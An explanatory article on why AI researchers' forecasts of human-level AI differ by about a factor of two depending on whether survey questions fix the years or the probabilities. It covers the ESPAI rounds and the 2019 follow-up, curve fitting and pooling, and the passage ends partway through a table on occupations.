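# Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions in surveys of AI timelines

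## Two ways to ask when human-level AI will arrive

In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked half of a large group of AI researchers how likely human-level AI was by certain future dates, and the answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach certain levels, and those answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

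Surveys of this kind are a common source for claims about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI systems will match or exceed people in all areas. A single date can't express how uncertain respondents are, so surveyors ask for probabilities tied to dates, in one of two ways. In the *fixed-years framing*, the surveyor names future dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and the respondent gives the probability that the event will have happened by each. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, the surveyor names probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent gives the number of years within which the event has each probability of happening.

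Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions are logically the same question. The difference between the forecasts they produce for the same event is the *framing gap*. In the 2023 survey results, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the gap is a factor of two. The best-known number from that survey, a 50% chance by 2047, combines the two halves of the sample, whose answers lie 17 years apart.

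### One curve, read from either axis

To see why the two questions are equivalent, take an invented researcher, Ana, and suppose she has a settled opinion about when machines will be able to do every task that people do. For any date, she can give the probability that it has happened by then:

| Years from now | Ana's probability that it has happened |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 30 | 50% |
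| 40 | 65% |
| 80 | 90% |

Her probabilities for these dates and all the dates between them form her *cumulative curve* (statisticians call it a cumulative distribution function). The curve plots probability against time, and it never falls, because anything that has happened within 20 years has also happened within 30. The date at which it reaches 50% is her *50% date*, here 30 years away.

F(t) is the height of the curve at t years. To answer a fixed-years question, Ana finds the given t on the bottom axis, goes up to the curve and reports the height, F(t). For 10, 20 and 40 years she answers 10%, 30% and 65%. To answer a fixed-probabilities question, she finds the given probability p on the side axis, goes across to the curve and reports the t at which F(t) = p. For 10%, 50% and 90% she answers 10, 30 and 80 years. All six answers are points on the same curve.

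The two sets of answers sample different points on Ana's probability curve, so her numbers differ between formats even though she is consistent. But each set limits the other. If her 50% date is 30 years away, her probability at 40 years must be at least 50%. If she had answered the fixed-years question with 35% at 40 years, she would have contradicted herself, because no probability curve fits both answers.

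Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the event never happens cannot give a year by which the probability reaches 90%, because their curve levels off at 80%. They can still answer the fixed-years question. Some respondents to the fixed-probabilities version typed "never" or "infinity", and for 2023 Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100,000,000 years.

Some respondents also break the rule that the curve cannot fall. The team checked 17,793 answers in the 2023 data and threw out 555 whose probabilities were lower for later dates. Those answers came from 206 published AI researchers, which suggests that at least some of them were not basing their numbers on any curve.

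### The surveys

Most of the evidence on the framing gap in AI forecasting comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, runs the survey with outside collaborators. Grace and John Salvatier worked on the first round, in 2016, with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the main results of that round. The team invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine learning conferences NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. In 2023 the team added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

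| Round | Open | Whom the team invited | Respondents | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | 2015 authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | a random half of 2021 authors at two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |

A fourth round followed in 2024, and AI Impacts has published its results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

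The questions stayed almost the same from round to round, so one can follow the framing gap over time. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences held opinions close to those of the full sample, which reduces the concern that the wider pool that year distorts comparisons with earlier rounds.

### What the respondents read

"Human-level AI" is vague, so the team asked about two more precisely defined events. One is *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people have adopted. A machine that could do every job in a hospital, but at twice the cost of the staff, would not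 count.

The other event is *full automation of labor*, or FAOL. An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". As with HLMI, it is enough that somebody could build the machines. The FAOL question had a longer lead-in. Respondents first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and gave a forecast for that. Researchers put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though the two definitions sound similar. That puzzle is separate from the framing gap, which appears when only the form of the question changes and the event stays the same.

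AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the HLMI question in two framings. The fixed-probabilities version reads "How many years until you expect:", followed by three lines, the middle one being "a 50% probability of HLMI existing?". The fixed-years version reads "How likely is it that HLMI exists:", followed by "in 10 years?" and so on. Both versions first ask respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) uses the same wording.

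Both versions of the question measure time from the present. The fixed-years version gives intervals such as "in 20 years", and the fixed-probabilities version asks for a number of years. A few respondents entered a calendar year such as 2033 instead, and the team converted these answers to numbers of years. The questions about occupations and narrower tasks also describe the probabilities in words, calling 10% a "small chance", 50% an "even chance" and 90% a "high chance". The HLMI question gives only the percentages.

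### Random halves

A computer randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two framings, with equal odds. Researchers who expect AI soon were therefore equally likely to get either framing, and the same is true of every other trait that might affect a forecast. With samples of this size, the two groups should hold very nearly the same beliefs on average. If their forecasts still differ systematically, the cause must be either the form of the question or how the analysts turned the answers into dates.

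To keep the survey short, the team gave each person only some of the topics, so not everyone got the HLMI question. The 2023 HLMI forecast is based on answers from 1,714 people, and the FAOL forecast on answers from 774. If the split was still even after unusable answers were removed, each of the two HLMI figures (34 years and 17 years) is based on answers from roughly 850 people.

Each respondent kept one framing for the whole survey, so those who gave probabilities for HLMI also gave probabilities for tasks such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition. Grace and colleagues say this was to minimize confusion. A respondent who had just filled three boxes with years could easily enter years instead of percentages in the next three. Grace repeats the reason in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods and adds that the other random assignments were independent of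 each other.

No respondent answered the same question both ways, so the data cannot show how any one researcher would have replied to the other version, or whether people notice the conflict and fix it when they see both. The contradiction is between two groups that ought to agree, and no individual respondent has contradicted themselves.

Each respondent saw the same framing throughout, but getting used to it probably didn't contribute to the gap between framings for HLMI. In the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires, the HLMI question and the occupations questions are each labelled "1 of 7", so anyone who got the HLMI question saw it first, before a habit could form. Habit could more easily have affected answers about narrower tasks, which came on the fifth page.

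### Forty years where there should be fifty

The dates in fixed-years questions vary by question, and published accounts of them differ. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives them as 10, 25 and 50 years. The results page for the same survey, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), has columns for 10, 20 and 50 years.

The printout of the 2016 questionnaire gives 10, 20 and 50 years for the occupations and for FAOL, and 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The paper's figure of 25 appears in neither set and seems to be a slip. The 40 was also a mistake, but it was in the survey that respondents saw. AI Impacts says on its results page that it was a typo. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that they kept the 40 in the 2022 questionnaire so that the rounds would stay comparable.

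That was probably the right decision, though it has a drawback. The fixed-years questions about HLMI and FAOL share no horizon beyond 20 years, so comparing the two at longer range requires an estimated curve. AI Impacts could enter only a lower bound for HLMI in the 50-year column of the 2016 results table. The mistake doesn't harm the comparison between the two framings of the HLMI question, since 40 years is as good a point on the curve as 50.

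### Why the team used both

Earlier surveys about human-level AI had mostly fixed the probabilities and asked for years. ESPAI modeled its HLMI question on one of these, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent expected a one-in-two chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. Their definition was easier to meet than ESPAI's, since it required a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while ESPAI's requires machines to do every task, and more cheaply. To compare new forecasts with the old ones, later surveys had to fix the probabilities too.

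Psychologists who study forecasting, by contrast, often ask people about an uncertain quantity, such as a price or a temperature, by naming values and asking how likely the quantity is to fall below each one. When the quantity is a date, this method is the fixed-years framing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites work by Thomas Wallsten and others in this tradition, who had already found that the two methods can give different answers.

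The 2016 team had one convention from their own field and another from people who study how to ask such questions, and they had seen in pilot studies that the choice mattered. They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing gives more accurate predictions, so they had no grounds to discard either half of their respondents and averaged the results from both framings.

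## How the two sets of answers are compared and pooled

Half of an ESPAI sample answers in percentages and the other half in years, so one set of answers can't be subtracted directly from the other. One way to compare them is to take a year from one set of questions and a probability from the other, then count the people in each half who give at least that probability by that year. This requires no assumption about the shape of anyone's cumulative curve. The published dates come from a more elaborate method, in which the analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves.

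### Counting people at one point

Take any date t and any probability p. If someone's probability at t is at least p, their curve has already reached p by then, so their date for p is t or earlier. The reverse also holds, because the curve never falls. If T(p) is the earliest date at which the curve F reaches p, then

F(t) ≥ p exactly when T(p) ≤ t.

Ana, the invented researcher, gives a 65% probability at 40 years and a 50% date of 30 years, so the later date has the higher probability.

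In a group, then, the share of people whose probability by t is at least p must equal the share whose date for p is t or earlier. In ESPAI, different people answer the two kinds of question, but they are assigned at random, so the two shares should differ only by chance. If they differ by more than that, there is a framing gap, whatever shape people's curves have. This test, the *same-point comparison*, can be made at nine points for each milestone, since the survey uses three dates and three probabilities.

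AI Impacts reports that in 2016 the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, so at least half of that group put the chance at 50% or more. In the fixed-years group, the median probability at 40 years was 30%, so fewer than half gave 50% or more, unless nobody answered between 30% and 50%. If the two groups had held the same beliefs, the fixed-years median at 40 years would have been about 50%.

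These medians show the direction of the mismatch but not its size, which matters because chance alone produces some mismatch. In 2016, 259 people answered the HLMI question, about 130 in each half, so two shares near 50% could easily differ by 12 percentage points by chance. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had 875 fixed-probabilities and 837 fixed-years answers, which reduced that margin to about 5 points.

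*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers and gives percentiles as well as medians, which allows a tighter comparison for the question about retail salespeople. In the fixed-probabilities half, 20 years was the 85th percentile of the answers for a 50% chance, so at least 85% of people said 20 years or sooner. In the fixed-years half, a quarter of people gave a chance of 30% or less within 20 years, so at most 75% gave 50% or more. The two shares differ by at least 10 points, and with about 390 people in each half, random variation would rarely produce a difference of more than 6.

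The drawback of the same-point comparison is that it gives a difference in shares of people, and most readers want a difference in years.

### From three answers to a curve

Analysts need whole probability curves to get a date from the fixed-years answers or to combine them with the fixed-probability answers, because "30%" cannot be averaged with "40 years". Adamczewski adds that each round's fixed-years question covers different calendar years, so comparing rounds also requires estimating probabilities for years between those on the questionnaire.

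The published method first turns each person's answers into three points, each with a date and a probability. After that, the analysts treat the points from both halves alike.

They then fit a *gamma curve* to each person's points. This is a standard curve for waiting times, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine it, a shape k and a scale θ, and the chance of the event arriving at around time t is proportional to

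t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ).

The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape, k, determines whether the event is most likely to arrive straight away (k of 1 or less) or whether the likelihood first builds to a peak (k above 1). Both are fitted by least squares, which means choosing the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared errors, (p − F(t))², over the three points. The errors are measured in probability for everyone, including the people who answered in years.

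Ana's fixed-probabilities answers were 10, 30 and 80 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. No gamma curve passes through all three points. The one through her 50% and 90% points gives a 15% chance at 10 years, where she said 10%. A least-squares fit spreads the error across the three points and puts her 50% date at about 31 years. If she had been asked the fixed-years questions instead, she would have answered 10%, 30% and 65% at 10, 20 and 40 years. A gamma curve fits those answers almost perfectly, with a 50% date of 30 or 31 years. For a consistent person with a curve like Ana's, the fitting therefore creates almost no gap between the two question types.

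Finally, the analysts take the mean of all the respondents' fitted curves at each date to get the pooled forecast. The published 50% date is when this mean curve crosses 50%. The figures of 17 and 34 years come from applying the same method to each half of the respondents separately.

### Whether the cleaning could have made the gap

The team removed or edited some answers before fitting. A cleaning rule could create or widen the gap only if it made the fixed-probability forecasts earlier or the fixed-year forecasts later.

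Recording "never" as 100 million years, by contrast, narrows the gap, because only fixed-probabilities respondents had a box in which "never" made sense as an answer, and such a late date makes their half later. The answer was rare for HLMI. In Adamczewski's figures for 2023, the mean number of years to a 90% chance is 457,000, while the median is 50. Four answers of 100 million in a group of 875 would produce almost exactly that mean. For the 50% chance, the mean of 1,310 years is too low to include any such answer, since just one would add 114,000 years to it.

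Grace and colleagues say that their analysis was insensitive to the exact value of the bound. That is what one would expect from averaging probabilities, because a curve that takes 100 million years to reach 90% looks much the same over the next century as one that takes ten thousand. (In 2022 they had replaced "never" with the largest number that any other respondent gave.)

The team removed answers with falling probabilities from both halves, and there is no obvious reason why this would make the two halves' answers differ more.

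A related rule concerns only the fixed-years half. Some people seem to have read the question as a request to divide 100% among the three dates. Someone who answers 10%, 30% and 60% in this spirit means that the event will certainly have happened by the last date, but the analysts read the last answer as a 60% chance. This misreading makes fixed-years forecasts too late, so it really could enlarge the gap. The team removed 117 answers that added up to 100%, but only where the same person had given falling probabilities to some other question. Anyone who misread the question and happened always to give rising numbers is still in the data, and nobody can tell them apart from a person who sincerely believes 10%, 30% and 60%. The cleaning shrinks this problem without removing it. (The paper is inconsistent about how common it was: one passage attributes the 117 answers to 67 people, and another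 counts 7 people.)

Incomplete answers are more worrying. The team dropped 568 of them, more than under any other rule. A sceptic asked to name a year for a 90% chance may leave the box empty and be dropped, while a sceptic in the fixed-years half can enter three low percentages and stay in. That would make the forecasts from the fixed-probabilities half look too early. Skip rates hint at this problem, since the question skipped most often, at nearly 10%, was the fixed-probabilities question about automating AI researchers. But for HLMI the fixed-probabilities half ended up slightly larger than the fixed-years half, at 875 against 837, and we would expect it to be smaller if many sceptics had dropped out.

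### Other curves and other averages

The gamma curve is a convenience, and Adamczewski points out that the ESPAI papers never justified it. He also notes that a curve with two adjustable numbers can match two arbitrary points but not three. He inspected the individual fits for 2023 and found that the typical one was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the poor fits, the least-squares curve tended to run close to two points and far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

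One respondent, for example, put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In odds, that turns 9 to 1 into roughly 7,000 to 1. Least squares tolerates this because it counts a miss of ten percentage points the same wherever it falls, although the step from 90% to nearly 100% is a much bigger change of opinion than the step from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski tried a different penalty, the log loss, which punishes misses near 0% and 100% more heavily:

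−Σ [p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t))].

This got rid of the worst fits. He also tried other standard families of curves, and a flexible family of his own design that always passes through all three points. None of these changes moved the pooled curve much. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, though most of the gamma fits were already decent.

His result doesn't fully rule out curve fitting as a cause of the framing gap. If the gamma curves made one half's forecasts too early and the other half's too late, the errors could cancel in the pooled curve and the gap would still be partly artificial. The unfitted answers are better evidence because they differ by a factor of two before any curve is fitted. In 2023 the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, and the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance at 40 years.

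A straight-line estimate gives nearly the same fixed-years date as the gamma curves. The mean answer in the fixed-years half was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40 years, and a line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years, compared with 34 from the fitted curves.

This works because the 2023 respondents reached 50%, on average, within the range of dates on the questionnaire. In 2016 the median fixed-years respondent had reached only 30% by the last date, so the 50% date is an extrapolation for most of the fixed-years group, and the assumed shape of the curve matters more. The journal version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also plots a smoothed line through all the 2016 data points, as a check that doesn't require individual gamma curves.

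The choice of average matters more than the choice of curve. If three people give 5%, 20% and 80% for the same date, the mean is 35% and the median is 20%. The mean is above the median when most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, as happens at early dates. At late dates the pattern reverses. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the pooled curve made from medians starts below the curve made from means, later overtakes it, and is steeper overall. The curves cross somewhere in the middle, so the choice of average has its largest effect on the early and late parts of the forecast. He notes that his preferred method, which uses medians, gives 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL very similar to the published ones.

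Taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability. Adamczewski says he believes this is a theorem but has not written down a proof. The same-point argument proves it, at least for an odd number of people. The median probability at t is at least p exactly when more than half of the people give a probability of at least p by t. Those are the same people whose date for p is t or earlier, so the median date for p is also t or earlier.

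Means do not have this property. The mean date is useless here because a few enormous answers dominate it. Adamczewski also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts. This method fails on this data because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole average zero. He is unsure which method is best and calls the published one, the mean of probabilities, a reasonable option.

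### Where the 24 years come from

In 2023, the pooled 50% date for HLMI was 24 years away, or 2047. In a simplified example, averaging two curves with 50% dates 17 and 34 years away can give a pooled date 24 years away.

Suppose that the curve for each half is exponential, which is the gamma curve with k = 1. If its 50% date is m years away, then F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), so the chance that the event is still to come halves every m years. With equal weight on the two halves, the pooled curve is

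F(t) = 1 − ½ (2^(−t/17) + 2^(−t/34)).

It reaches 50% when the two powers of 2 add up to 1. Write x for 2^(−t/34). Then 2^(−t/17) is x², and the condition becomes x² + x = 1, which gives x = 0.618. So

t = 34 × log₂(1/0.618) = 34 × log₂(1.618) ≈ 23.6 years.

| Years from now | Fixed-probabilities half | Fixed-years half | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 50% | 29% | 40% |
| 23.6 | 62% | 38% | 50% |
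| 34 | 75% | 50% | 63% |

The pooled date is earlier than 25.5 years, the midpoint of 17 and 34, because the analysts average probabilities and not dates.

Real answers are not exponential, and each half's real curve is an average of hundreds of different ones. The example happens to match the published curve well near the middle and badly further out. It reaches 80% after 58 years, while the published curve takes 87 years, until 2110. The match near the middle also holds for the previous round, for which Grace (2022) reported that the fixed-probabilities half reached 50% after 29 years, the fixed-years half after 46, and the pooled curve after 37. Pooling exponential curves that reach 50% after 29 and 46 years would give 36.

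Neither half gave the pooled date of 24 years. At that point, the fixed-probabilities half was already well past 50% and the fixed-years half was still below it. The pooled date also depends on how many people are assigned to each framing. Grace and colleagues describe the two framings as having equal weight, which is almost exactly true because the sample was split nearly evenly. In the exponential example, with respondents' views about AI unchanged, giving three quarters of the sample the fixed-years questions would move the pooled date to 28 years, and giving three quarters the fixed-probabilities questions would move it to 20.

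The confidence band that the ESPAI papers draw around the pooled curve leaves out the difference between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers. For the 2016 results, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* computed the band by redrawing respondents at random from its sample 10,000 times and recalculating the mean curve each time. Every redraw contains roughly the same mix of framings, so the band reflects how much the average might shift with a different draw of people. With thousands of respondents, the band becomes very narrow, however far apart the two groups' answers are.

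## The size of the gap in each survey

Researchers who got the fixed-years framing gave later forecasts for HLMI in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI and in a separate survey from late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2019 results. That survey used a new definition of human-level AI for most respondents, but it asked the people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 the HLMI question again in its old wording.

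### Medians before any curve fitting

The table gives the median answers to the HLMI question. The two middle rows cover the same 49 people, who answered twice. Of these, 27 had the fixed-probabilities framing both times and 22 had the fixed-years framing both times.

| Survey | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, all respondents | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% |
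| 2016, the 49 who answered again | 17, 47, 97 | 2%, 10%, 22% |
| 2019, the same 49 | 20, 40, 100 | 1%, 4%, 10% |
| 2023, all respondents | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |

The first row comes from AI Impacts and the last from Adamczewski. For 2022, AI Impacts published fitted dates, which appear later in this section.

In the 2016 survey, the two framings produced probabilities of 50% and 30% at 40 years. In 2023, the same disagreement appeared at 20 years. Forecasts in both framings had become much earlier between the two surveys.

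The gap can also be measured in years wherever the medians of both halves reach the same probability. In 2016 the medians reached 10% after 15 and 20 years, and in 2023 after 5 and 10 years, so the gap was five years in both surveys. At 50%, the 2023 gap was 20 years (20 against 40). The gap in years therefore depends heavily on the probability chosen. The 2023 ratio was the same at both levels, with the fixed-years half taking twice as long as the other half.

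These ratios are only rough, because people answer in round numbers. In the two rows for all respondents, 11 of the 12 medians are multiples of five, and a small change in opinion can move a median from 10 years to 5 or leave it unchanged.

Answers also vary far more among researchers given the same framing than between the two framings. In Adamczewski's figures for 2023, the 15th and 85th percentiles of the fixed-probabilities answers for a 50% chance were 7 and 50 years, a factor of seven. In the fixed-years half, the same percentiles for the chance within 40 years were 10% and 95%. The framing someone got is therefore a poor guide to their forecast. But averaging hundreds of answers mostly cancels out individual differences, while the effect of the framing remains because it pushes everyone in a group the same way.

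### The 2016 regression

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, plots a fitted curve for each framing but gives a 50% date only for the two combined, which was 45 years away. Its numerical estimate of the gap comes from a regression on the 50% dates from each person's fitted curve. The regression estimates how the logarithm of the number of years varied with the framing and with the person's gender, citation count, seniority and the region where they were an undergraduate.

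Adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so each coefficient in this regression stands for a multiplication. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing is −0.34, and

e^(−0.34) = 0.71.

Among otherwise similar people, those given the fixed-probabilities framing gave timelines about 29% shorter. For a man who had studied in Asia and had an average citation count and seniority, the regression implies a 50% date about 38 years away in the fixed-years framing and 27 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing. For a similar man who had studied in North America, the dates are about 110 and 78 years away. The gap is 11 years for the first man and 32 for the second because the framing has the same proportional effect on everyone in the model.

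The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to −0.01, or dates between 49% and 1% shorter. The p-value is 0.044, so if the framing made no difference, a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur by chance in about one in 23 surveys. On its own, that would be weak evidence for an effect, but the estimate is much more useful as one of several that agree in direction.

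Where respondents had studied had a larger influence in the regression than the framing did. Having studied in North America instead of Asia multiplied the expected date by 2.9, while getting the fixed-years framing instead of the fixed-probabilities one multiplied it by 1.4. However, region reflects a difference between the respondents themselves, whereas a computer assigned the framing at random.

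### A different definition in 2019

Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, and used forecasts from 289 of them. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier target than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The fixed-year questions covered 10, 20 and 50 years.

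AI Impacts warns that the rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare directly with ESPAI. This matters less for the framing gap, which is measured between two halves of the 2019 sample that both read the same new definition.

Zhang and colleagues ran a regression like the one for 2016, but with more background variables, and found a coefficient of −0.570 for the fixed-probabilities framing, with a standard error of 0.195. They mistakenly describe this as timelines being 57% shorter. Because the outcome is a logarithm, the coefficient means that timelines were e^(−0.570) = 0.57 times as long under that framing, or 43% shorter, with a 95% interval of 17% to 61% shorter.

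They also ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not survive a Holm correction. When researchers test many variables, some will look important by chance, so Holm's method requires stronger evidence for each. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Their full model has 16 predictors, so counting only those, the threshold is about 0.003. The p-value for the framing is slightly too high, at just under 0.004.

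The correction for testing 16 predictors seems too strict for framing. It is meant for cases where nobody knew beforehand which predictors would matter, but the 2016 team had already reported a framing effect in the same direction. Framing was also randomly assigned, which rules out most of the other explanations that could apply to a predictor like citation count. There is therefore fairly clear evidence that the 2016 finding repeated.

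The 2019 coefficient is larger than the 2016 one, but the difference (0.23) is smaller than its standard error (0.26), so both could easily be noisy measurements of the same effect. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives timelines about 35% shorter for fixed-probability questions than for fixed-year questions, with an interval from 17% to 50%.

Changing the definition, by contrast, seems to have made almost no difference. The 2019 survey's pooled 50% date was 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers by the same method, they got 2058 for the harder target. The surveys were three years apart and had mostly different respondents, so other changes may have hidden an effect of the definition. Still, it's uncomfortable that the dates differed so much more between two versions of one question than between two substantively different targets.

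### People who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey, got 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to a usable HLMI forecast from that survey. Among these 49 people, the median member of the fixed-probabilities group in 2019 expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while the median member of the fixed-years group gave a 10% chance for the same period. In the full 2016 sample, the fixed-years median for 40 years was 30%.

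However, the groups had only 27 and 22 people, so the shares giving HLMI at least a 50% chance within 40 years could differ by almost 30 percentage points through chance alone. Each person also got the same framing in 2019 as in 2016, so the 2019 answers are not an independent test of the gap. If the fixed-years group happened to contain more sceptics in 2016, it contained the same sceptics in 2019.

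In 2019, the fixed-years group gave lower median probabilities at all three dates than it had in the earlier survey. A test comparing each person's answers across the two surveys gives a p-value of 0.026 for this change. For the fixed-probabilities group, the p-value is 0.86, and the median for a 50% chance moved earlier, from 47 years to 40. Zhang and colleagues report that the pooled 50% date for all 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076. Judging by the medians, most of that delay came from the 22 people in the fixed-years group.

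The evidence is too thin to conclude that the gap widened among the same people between 2016 and 2019. A significant change in one small group and an insignificant change in another don't show that the groups changed by different amounts, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant change when they tested the 49 people together.

### Fitted dates in 2022 and 2023

Published 50% dates are available for each framing from 2022 on. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022) gives the 2022 figures, and the 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. For these surveys, the ratio in the table is the fixed-years date divided by the fixed-probabilities date. For 2016 and 2019, the ratio comes from the regressions.

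| Survey | Forecasts | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Gap | Ratio | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 259 | – | – | – | 1.4 | 45 years |
| 2019 (easier definition) | 289 | – | – | – | 1.8 | 41 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 29 years | 46 years | 17 years | 1.6 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 17 years | 34 years | 17 years | 2.0 | 24 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the estimated time until the 50% date fell by 12 years in both framings, from 29 to 17 years with fixed probabilities and from 46 to 34 years with fixed years. The gap stayed at 17 years, but the fixed-probabilities estimate fell by 41% and the fixed-years estimate by 26%, so the ratio between them rose from about 1.6 to 2.

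Whether the framing effect grew therefore depends on how it works. If the fixed-years framing adds a set number of years to a forecast, nothing changed between the two surveys. If it multiplies forecasts, as in the regressions, the effect became stronger. If the ratio had stayed at its 2022 level, the 2023 fixed-probabilities date of 17 years would have corresponded to a fixed-years date of 27 years, and the gap would have shrunk to 10 years.

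It is unclear from the data whether the ratio really changed between 2022 and 2023. If answers in the later surveys were as noisy as those from 2016, and the standard error shrank only because the samples were larger, the 95% ranges for the ratio would be roughly 1.2 to 2.0 in 2022 and 1.8 to 2.3 in 2023. Even if the true ratio was the same in both years, chance would produce a change at least as big as the one from 1.6 to 2 about one time in ten. The corresponding ranges are 1.0 to 2.0 for the 2016 regression and 1.2 to 2.6 for the 2019 one. A constant ratio of 1.8 or 1.9 falls within all four ranges.

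(The comparison across the four surveys is loose in another way. In the regressions, the ratio compares the 50% dates of individual people. For 2022 and 2023, it compares the dates at which two average curves cross 50%, and these needn't give exactly the same number.)

The surveys are also consistent with a constant gap in years. Assume each half's curve in 2016 was exponential, as in the earlier worked example of pooling, and the fixed-years half took 1.4 times as long to reach 50% as the fixed-probabilities half. A pooled date of 45 years then implies that the two halves reached 50% after about 38 and 54 years. This gap of 16 years is close to the 17 years in the later surveys, though such a close match is probably a coincidence. The two ends of the confidence interval for the 2016 ratio give gaps of less than 1 year and about 31 years.

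The 2022 figures are also preliminary. Grace published them in August 2022, and the team later changed its code and improved its data cleaning, which moved the pooled date from 2059 to 2060. Similar small changes in the two halves could make the 17-year gap about a year larger or smaller, which wouldn't change the overall result.

### The gap compared with the change in forecasts

The most widely discussed result of the 2023 survey was that the pooled date for HLMI had moved 13 years earlier in about a year, from 2060 to 2047. The gap between the two framings is 17 years, which is larger than that shift and far larger than the one-year shift over the previous six years, from 2061 to 2060.

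Framing is unlikely to explain the 13-year shift. The team used both framings in both years, in nearly equal proportions, so framing affected the 2022 and 2023 dates in much the same way. Grace and colleagues point out that even the fixed-years date in 2023, at 34 years, was earlier than the pooled date in 2022, at 37 years. Comparisons within each framing give stronger evidence, because the date came 12 years closer in both. In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues also tested the change within the fixed-probabilities group, using a method that limits the influence of extreme answers, and found a p-value of 0.0001.

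Comparing surveys that used different framings can give a false picture of how forecasts changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12 years under each framing. If one team had asked only the fixed-probabilities questions in 2022 and another only the fixed-years questions in 2023, the reported time would have risen from 29 years to 34, and a reader would have concluded that researchers had become more sceptical about HLMI. With the framings swapped, the reported time would have fallen by 29 years, from 46 to 17.

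This problem affects comparisons between ESPAI and earlier surveys, which mostly fixed the probabilities. In 2016, AI Impacts dealt with it by using only the answers from the fixed-probabilities half instead of the pooled date. The median date in that half for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2057, while the earlier surveys AI Impacts knew of had medians between 2035 and 2050. The 2016 respondents therefore gave later dates even in the framing that produces earlier ones, although they were also asked about a more demanding kind of machine. Using the pooled date of 2061 would have added four years to the difference only because half of the new respondents had answered a different form of the question.

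## The gap for jobs, narrower tasks and other questions

The ESPAI team also asked about more ordinary things than HLMI, such as when machines could do a truck driver's job or fold laundry. The fixed-years framing produced later forecasts for most of these too, so the gap may not arise simply because HLMI is a strange event that people have never thought about in terms of probabilities. The size of the gap varies a lot, and in some cases it disappears or reverses.

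### Occupations in 2016

For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts published median answers in both framings for four occupations, for FAOL, and for an occupation each respondent expected to be among the last to be automated. In eight cases, the median date in the fixed-probabilities half was exactly 10, 20 or 50 years, the same dates used in the fixed-years questions. These cases can be compared directly, and the two percentages in each row would match if the halves agreed.

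| Occupation | Years from 2016 | Chance, fixed probabilities | Chance, fixed years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
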